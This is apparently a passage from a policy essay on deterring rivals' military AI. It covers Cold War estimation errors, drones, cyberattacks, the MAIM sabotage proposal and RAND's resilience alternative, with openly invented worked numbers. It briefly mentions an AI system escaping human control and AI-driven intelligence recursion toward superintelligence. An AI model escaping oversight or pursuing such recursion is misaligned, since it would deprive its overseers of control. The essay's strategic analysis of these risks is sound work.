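Reassuring allies may take more certainty than deterring enemies. Geist and Lohn quote Denis Healey, a former British defence minister, who thought 5 percent credibility was enough to deter the Russians but it took 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. An alliance that relies on vague hints about its AI might deter its enemies and still worry its own members.

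### When cautious planning is cheaper

American estimators in the 1950s often leaned towards the worst plausible case. Garthoff writes that they reasoned an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". This is a respectable argument, because wars do far more harm than most precautions.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival's AI is as good as a government fears, and that if so, the rival will attack unless the government takes precautions. If a war would cause a loss of 1,000 units and the precautions a loss of 40, the precautions are worth taking because they prevent an expected loss of 100. But if they also frighten the rival and so add 7 percentage points to the chance of war, they reduce the expected loss from war by only 30 and are no longer worth taking.

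The argument for caution is therefore convincing for precautions that do not threaten anyone, such as aircraft shelters, decoys, spare communication links and repairs to vulnerable software. It is much weaker for launch on warning or for new weapons that could destroy a rival's missiles. Garthoff mainly criticizes the estimators for treating Soviet forces as fixed and rarely considering that American preparations might cause the Soviet Union to build more.

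Planning for the worst case also requires deciding which case is worst. American analysts concentrated on a Soviet attack on the United States. They overestimated the bombers and missiles that could carry it out, and for years underestimated the forces facing Europe. A planner who prepares for the most frightening use of a rival's AI can similarly miss the most likely one.

### When political aims matter more

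Adversaries do not attack just because an attack would succeed. In February 1960, American estimators judged that even if Soviet leaders believed they could win a general war, they would probably prefer to use their advantage for political and psychological pressure. If that was true, errors about the number of Soviet bombers could not have mattered much to deterrence. Between 1955 and 1970, American intelligence badly overestimated Soviet forces at some points and badly underestimated them at others, and neither side started a nuclear war.

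Under the inequality, estimates of AI matter most when the adversary has a serious grievance but can still live with the present situation. If S is 80, because the adversary is content with peace, it will not attack even with a p of 0.8 and no fear of punishment, since an attack would be worth only 72. If S is −100, because the adversary expects to be destroyed anyway, then even with a p of 0.5 the defender needs an r above 0.65 to deter it, which the defender may not be able to achieve.

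A government can't safely assume that a rival is content, however, because intentions are harder to estimate than weapons. In December 1950, American intelligence agencies wrote that they could not rule out that Moscow had already decided on general war. Ten years later, most of them thought Soviet leaders wanted to avoid such a war, but the Air Force kept dissenting for three decades. A rival's aims can also change within days in a crisis, so an underestimate of its AI that was once harmless may become dangerous.

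### Which error costs more

In nuclear deterrence, the potential punishment is so large that errors about p hardly matter as long as the second strike is safe. If C is 10,000 instead of 200, the defender needs an r of 0.3 percent when p is 0.5 and 0.72 percent when p is 0.8. A country with submarines that no rival can find has an r far above both figures. For that country, overestimating a rival's AI is more dangerous than underestimating it, because overestimating could lead it to launch on warning unnecessarily.

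Errors about r are different. If a country has a few dozen launchers, most of them in known garrisons, its deterrent may depend on whether a rival can find the rest. Its worst mistake is to miss a real threat to those launchers, either by underrating the rival's software or by assuming the rival will use it for something else. It should probably accept a good deal of overinsurance, provided it spends the money on hiding and protecting its weapons and not on firing them faster.

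In conventional deterrence, underestimation usually does more harm. If the adversary expects no punishment, an attack in the example is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.29. A defender that puts p at 0.25 thinks it is safe, but if AI has raised p to 0.4, an attack is worth 16 to the adversary, and the defender may lose territory before it can correct the mistake. Overestimation does less harm if the defender responds by buying more ammunition, shelters and air defences, which would also be useful against an army without AI. It becomes dangerous if the defender mobilises early or strikes first.

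Misjudging how an adversary will use AI can waste even a large conventional effort. In the earlier example of an invasion of Taiwan, even drones with onboard guidance failed to stop the fleet if China used AI to destroy 70 percent of them before the fleet sailed. If Taiwan expected China to use AI mainly to jam and shoot down drones over the strait, it might spend its money on even better guidance. It would gain more from shelters that kept another 600 drones intact, because saving that many would be enough to stop the fleet.

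## Deciding which AI capabilities to deter

Taiwan's choice between better guidance and better shelters for its drones is an example of a wider problem. No government can deter everything a rival does with AI, which the rival may be using in logistics, weapons, intelligence and commercial software at once. A government has to choose which acts it most wants to prevent. That choice depends on how sophisticated the rival's AI is and how the rival uses it, because a threat or defence that works against one combination may be useless against another.

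### Development, use and the target of a threat

A government can try to stop a rival from developing an AI capability, or only from using it. Lonergan thinks development would be much harder to deter. Nobody can describe exactly what a future system will do, so a government can't say clearly what it is forbidding or recognise when a rival is close. If both sides expect the system to bring an enormous advantage (a very large B in the inequality), few threats will outweigh it. A threat against development also assumes that a rival with a powerful new model will manage to build it into its armed forces. Lonergan sees one possible way to deter development, which is to threaten the power supplies, data centres and chips that further progress depends on.

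Some dangerous research may need very little of these. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, compares two ways of looking for a new method of breaking codes. Six experts earning $20,000 a month each might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of more than $1 million. AI could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most would probably be worse than the experts' idea, but that hardly matters when a computer can quickly check which ones work. The paper puts finding new ways to detect submarines in the same class of problem. If a rival worked on such problems this way, outsiders would see almost nothing that they could threaten.

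Deterring use is more practical because a government can name an act that both sides would recognise, such as an attack on its early-warning satellites, whatever software the attacker runs. The government may still struggle to show that the act was deliberate. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that complex military AI will have accidents that look much like enemy interference. If a drone crosses a border and opens fire, even its own government may not know whether the software failed or someone hacked it.

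Scholars usually think general deterrence is easier than deterring a particular attack in a crisis. Lonergan suggests that AI may reverse this, as computer networks seem to have done. Great powers have mostly failed to deter malicious hacking in general but have had more success with specific attacks in specific circumstances. Warning a rival never to use AI for military purposes would not work, since every major power already does. A warning against sending armed drones across a ceasefire line without a human operator would at least be clear, and an observer could sometimes tell whether the other side had complied.

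The threat also needs a target. Private companies build most advanced AI, and a company may care more about losing customers or chip supplies than about a foreign government's military threats. Its home government may not fully control it, and may need the company's help to carry out its own threats. Generous and colleagues also consider an AI system that has escaped human control. Threats of retaliation might have no effect on such a system, so instead of deterrence they recommend monitoring for one and preparing teams to respond.

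### Matching the strategy to the use

Besides denial and punishment, a government can rely on resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and keep working. Resilience suits attacks that a defender can't reliably stop or trace. It also discourages them, since an attack that changes little is hardly worth making. Negotiation can help when both sides fear the same act. For each of four cases, the table gives the strategy that seems to fit best and the part of the rival's system that matters most to the defender.

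| The rival's AI and its use | Example | Best fit | Part that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, for tactical support | Drones that recognise vehicles in the last seconds of flight | Denial | Weapons and their production |
| Advanced, for tactical support | Software that plans an offensive and redirects thousands of drones as it unfolds | Resilience | Communications and data |
| Basic, against strategic forces | Software that searches satellite images for mobile launchers | Denial | Sensors |
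| Advanced, against strategic forces | Software that tracks launchers and submarines together, or breaks into nuclear command networks | Punishment, with negotiation | Models and data |

In the first case, the AI model matters least. It can run on a $100 computer, and a slightly worse model would do nearly as well. The danger comes from large numbers of precise drones, so the defender should ask how many the rival can build each month and whether its own shelters, nets and interceptors can cope with them.

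Software that plans a whole offensive is harder to prepare for, because the defender can't predict what it will recommend. But it needs fresh data from the front and a way to send out new orders, so it loses much of its value when those links fail. The defender's own AI has the same weakness. Kunertova advises NATO to practise passing information over backup systems, and finds that people are more vulnerable than the data, the algorithms or the computers. Backup systems won't help planners who can no longer work without the software.

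Basic software for finding launchers depends on what its sensors can see, so a state can counter it better by covering its launchers, moving them and using decoys than by threatening an adversary that uses it. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in 2025, despite Moscow's nuclear warnings, is a reason to doubt that such threats would work.

Advanced AI aimed at the same forces poses a different problem because the defender may not know which of its protections still work. Punishment becomes the best remaining deterrent, and the threat is fairly believable because the defender's survival is at stake. But the defender must still be able to retaliate, and Generous and colleagues doubt that existing weapons can adapt fast enough. The first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. Generous and colleagues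 propose preparing many different means of retaliation so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all, although they concede that this could start an arms race. Two nuclear powers might also agree to keep out of each other's nuclear command networks. Both would have a strong interest in keeping that promise, although neither could verify it.

The first and third cases could involve the same image-recognition model, but they call for different strategies because the tasks differ. This suggests that a planner who can learn only one thing about a rival's AI should usually find out what it is for. The AI's sophistication then affects how urgent the problem is and whether denial will be enough.

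Kunertova's research offers some support. At a workshop in Washington, experts ranked possible responses to a hypothetical mass attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They rejected using a nuclear explosion to burn out the drones' electronics. Kunertova concludes that how far such a conflict escalates depends on the target, damage and casualties, not on the presence of AI. One workshop on a hypothetical attack is weak evidence of what governments would do, especially the Russian government.

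### When AI makes ordinary cyberattacks cheaper

Cyberattacks show how easily a government could try to deter the wrong capability. Lonergan expects AI to increase their speed and scale. Suppose a government sees a sharp rise in attacks by people using AI agents, many of which run on free models that anyone can download. The attackers use familiar methods, only faster and more cheaply, and ordinary security precautions would stop nearly all of them.

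Threatening whoever builds or misuses the most advanced models would do little to deter AI-assisted attacks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a criminal group earns $50,000 from each successful break-in and succeeds against one target in 200, so each attempt brings in $250 on average. When an attempt took $500 worth of skilled work, the group did not bother. With AI, an attempt costs $50, leaving an average profit of $200 per attempt.

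| Response | What it would take to make an attempt unprofitable |
|---|---|
| Punishment | A penalty worth over $2 million to the group, if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught per attempt |
| Removing the best models | An increase in cost from $50 to over $250, though free models remain available |
| Better defence | Stopping more than four-fifths of the attacks that now succeed |

Ordinary precautions would be enough in this case because they stop nearly all of the attacks, so denial is the best fit. The parts of the attacker's system hardly matter, because he can replace any of them by the next day. Companies can help by checking who is buying access to their models, but this would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

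This case is hard because defence is uneven. If banks fix their software, criminals may turn to hospitals and town councils that have not fixed theirs. The defending government also sees only the attacks that someone detects, and a rival state using an advanced model to find unknown flaws would try to avoid detection. A threat to punish an attack that shut down a national power grid would be much more credible than a threat to punish ordinary theft. But Generous and colleagues warn that AI may make the perpetrators of sophisticated cyberattacks harder to identify, which would lower r. A government would do well to defend against the common attacks and save its threats for the few that could do national damage.

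### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring development is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They argued that a state with sole control of it might develop weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence, while a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project to prevent either outcome, starting with covert operations and perhaps ending with attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try to build superintelligence.

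The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the Soviet Union and the United States could each destroy the other even after being attacked. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to strike first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction and say the comparison was only meant to help explain the idea. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

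MAIM is both a forecast that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they make the arrangement more stable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely the forecast is to hold, assuming that the United States is ahead. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The three estimates are one analyst's guesses, and raising each by ten percentage points would bring the result to 39 percent.

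Critics have disputed the first of these steps. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and in related work with Delaney, objects partly that the United States and China are only months apart, so neither may gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI does AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. If dozens of warheads survived, a weaker country could still deter a stronger one.

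### Whether a rival could see the project

For MAIM to work, a government has to know when a foreign project has become dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as a red line that would trigger sabotage, and expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. Mazarr, of RAND, doubts that a government would ever know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, partly because he sees no obvious threshold.

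*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a state can approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack, because AI takes over research gradually. If AI completes its share of the research almost instantly and the human share sets the pace, research runs twice as fast when AI does half the work, 10 times as fast at 90 percent, and 100 times as fast at 99 percent. Experiments also take computing time, so the real gains would be smaller. But a laboratory at 99 percent would not have crossed a red line drawn at full automation, because people still do some of the work.

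Jason Ross Arnold gives other reasons for doubt in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. The United States has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to make its projects look less advanced than they are. A spy who can see how advanced a rival's work is may also be able to steal it, so each side may treat monitoring as an attempt to win the race.

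Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line lies. This example is weaker support than it seems, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, and the victim can then decide whether the attack was bad enough to answer. A research project could cross its red line without any such event.

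Their better answer is inspections, which states might accept under threat of sabotage. MIRI finds this circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. That objection doesn't fully hold, since a state might accept limited inspections early on, while its projects were still harmless and it had little to hide. It would be much less willing once it thought it was winning.

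### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think far less would be enough. The most advanced models need huge data centres, which are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. Most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a state in a hurry would want to spend on research.

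A capable state could probably do serious damage to a rival's AI project, but it is less clear that the damage would last. A laboratory that finds its model has been corrupted can go back to an earlier copy. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

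Delay does not necessarily help the side that is behind. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and sabotage delays its victim by six months. If only China attacks, the American lead shrinks to two months. If the United States responds in kind, both countries finish six months later and the lead is eight months again.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it will delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on verifiable limits. This more modest claim is easier to defend. A six-month delay would be useful if governments used it to negotiate or to make the technology safer, though it would be of little value to a country that expected to lose anyway.

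### Whether the threat would deter

Mazarr and the other RAND critics argue that even a credible threat might fail, because a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If either outcome would leave the state with nothing, continuing to race is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to work.

Hendrycks and Khoja would threaten sabotage only over especially risky methods, so a state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its AI. Suppose keeping it is worth 60 to the state, racing successfully is worth 1,000, and being sabotaged is worth 0. The state should then hold back if sabotage would work more than 94 percent of the time. If sabotage worked 90 percent of the time, racing would be worth 100 on average and the state would race.

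| What the state loses if sabotage works | What it keeps if it holds back | Success rate needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| The programme | Nothing | 100 percent |
| The programme | Its other AI, worth 60 | 94 percent |
| The programme, and other assets worth 500 | Its other AI, worth 60 | 63 percent |

The reply therefore works in principle, but it needs sabotage to be far more reliable than MIRI expects. As the last row shows, a rival that also destroys factories or ports can deter with much less reliable sabotage. MIRI thinks MAIM would drift this way, from denial to punishment, and that the risk of war would rise as it did.

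The threat must also be credible. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and American officials might take another for a bluff. He thinks starting with minor sabotage would help show that China was serious. Wildeford, Delaney and another critic, David Abecassis, also question whether governments have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence services need little persuading to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. They add that governments' views of what is acceptable can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

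So far, however, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to behave as MAIM predicts. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. MIRI asks why states have not gone beyond export controls if they already see the danger. States might be carrying out covert sabotage, but sabotage that nobody knows about does not deter anyone else, so the forecast remains mostly unproven.

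### Whether sabotage could stay limited

MAIM's supporters expect states to climb an escalation ladder, starting with small, deniable acts, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse happened. They also propose building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence.

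Mazarr expects the threat of sabotage to encourage haste rather than restraint. If superintelligence would let its owner block any attack, a state that fears sabotage has a reason to finish building it first, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike earlier. With each side having poor intelligence about the other, he and his colleagues foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". An attacker's claim of self-defence would not calm the situation, because the country under attack would be unlikely to agree that it had started the war.

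Delaney estimates a 25 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States backs down, and a 17 percent chance that China sabotages it and the United States keeps going. In some of the latter cases, American laboratories would simply continue their work in better-protected buildings, but others might escalate. Delaney thinks sabotage on American soil would seem less shocking if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan.

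Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by arguing that a race to superintelligence would invite conflict even if nobody had thought of MAIM. This is fair, but it doesn't show that MAIM would make conflict less likely. That depends on whether a more open discussion of red lines would prevent more mistaken attacks than a standing threat of sabotage would cause.

MAIM also conflicts with the case for better computer security. Its supporters want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a serious escalation. Delaney mentions stopping short of the highest level of computer security as one way to keep the projects visible. But a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can enter may also be open to criminals and to governments that want to steal the model instead of destroying it.

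### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative in RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They look for measures the United States could take on its own to get through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), without having to win a race or slow one down. They recommend making America's AI industry resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve little, and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. They took the idea from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

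In the inequality, resilience lowers p for an adversary considering an attack on American data centres, and military countermeasures lower p for one that hopes to use AI in a war. Neither requires threatening to attack first, so both should reduce the adversary's S less than MAIM would.

Mazarr's own proposal is similar but more detailed. He would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress carefully, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. He considers wider resilience most important, which includes dispersing AI facilities, protecting power and water supplies, and practising how to work when systems fail. Another RAND paper describes AI competition as a pentathlon and argues that managing AI risks well could help a country in all five races. The agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it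 looks, because they come from one institution and Mueller helped write both the early critique of MAIM and the Rideout paper.

Mazarr is confident largely because he expects superintelligence to arrive slowly and unevenly, through many small improvements. A new drug or weapon would still have to be tested and manufactured, and a country that led in software might not lead in biology. If he is right, defenders will have time to respond to each change. But a country might protect its data centres and power stations very well and still face weapons it had never considered if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion.

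Even on a gradual path, countering new AI-enabled forces would mean buying equipment much faster than governments usually do. A rival can improve its drones with a software update long before a ten-year procurement programme delivers a response. This seems to be the hardest part of the Rideout strategy to carry out, because governments are used to buying shelters and backup networks but not to adapting their militaries quickly.

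Resilience could also look threatening. If a government moves its AI work into hidden, fortified sites only to protect it from sabotage, a rival could still think it is preparing to race to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret and heavily protected race would cause panic. Spare generators, repaired software and backup networks avoid this problem because they don't hide what a country's laboratories are doing.

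### How each strategy fails when intelligence is wrong

All of these strategies depend on information, but they need different amounts of it and it goes out of date at different speeds.

| Strategy | What the government must know | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Which weapons and sensors the rival will use, and for what | Strong defences in the wrong place |
| Punishment | Who attacked, and what their leaders value | Retaliation against the wrong country, or a threat that frightens nobody |
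| MAIM | How close a secret project is to a dangerous capability | Sabotage of a harmless project, or none of a dangerous one |
| Resilience | Which of its own systems are exposed | Hidden weak points, or protection against yesterday's attack |
| Negotiation | Whether the rival is keeping its side of the agreement | Restraint by one side only, or the collapse of a useful agreement |

MAIM requires the information that is hardest to get and leaves the least time to get it. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistaking this for a surge towards superintelligence. The mistake could lead to sabotage, retaliation and a wider conflict over a project that threatened nobody. In the opposite case, American intelligence misses a new kind of model and Washington does nothing until it is too late.

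To compare the consequences of error, suppose that a rival's dominance would do a country 1,000 units of harm. Sabotage would prevent it half the time but carries a 20 percent chance of a war that does 800 units of harm, for an expected harm of 160. Resilience would take resources worth 40 units and reduce the harm from dominance by 30 percent. On these invented figures, sabotage is worthwhile if the chance of dominance is above 32 percent, and resilience if it is above about 13 percent.

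If analysts put that chance at 40 percent when it is really 10, a government that relies on sabotage loses 110 on average, while one that relies on resilience loses only 10. If analysts say 10 percent when the chance is really 40, the government will do neither, and it misses out on an average gain of 80 from resilience or 40 from sabotage. Resilience is therefore a safe response to an exaggerated threat, but a government that underestimates the threat won't pay for resilience and so won't be protected by it.

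The government can reduce that danger by choosing measures that would be worth the money anyway. Better computer security protects against ordinary criminals, so the government can buy it without first settling how close a rival's laboratory is to superintelligence. Measures against a particular capability, such as a new way of tracking submarines, have no such second use. Officials would need to decide in advance what evidence would justify paying for them and how often to look for it. Because a submarine takes more than ten years to build, they may have to start building one before the evidence is good.
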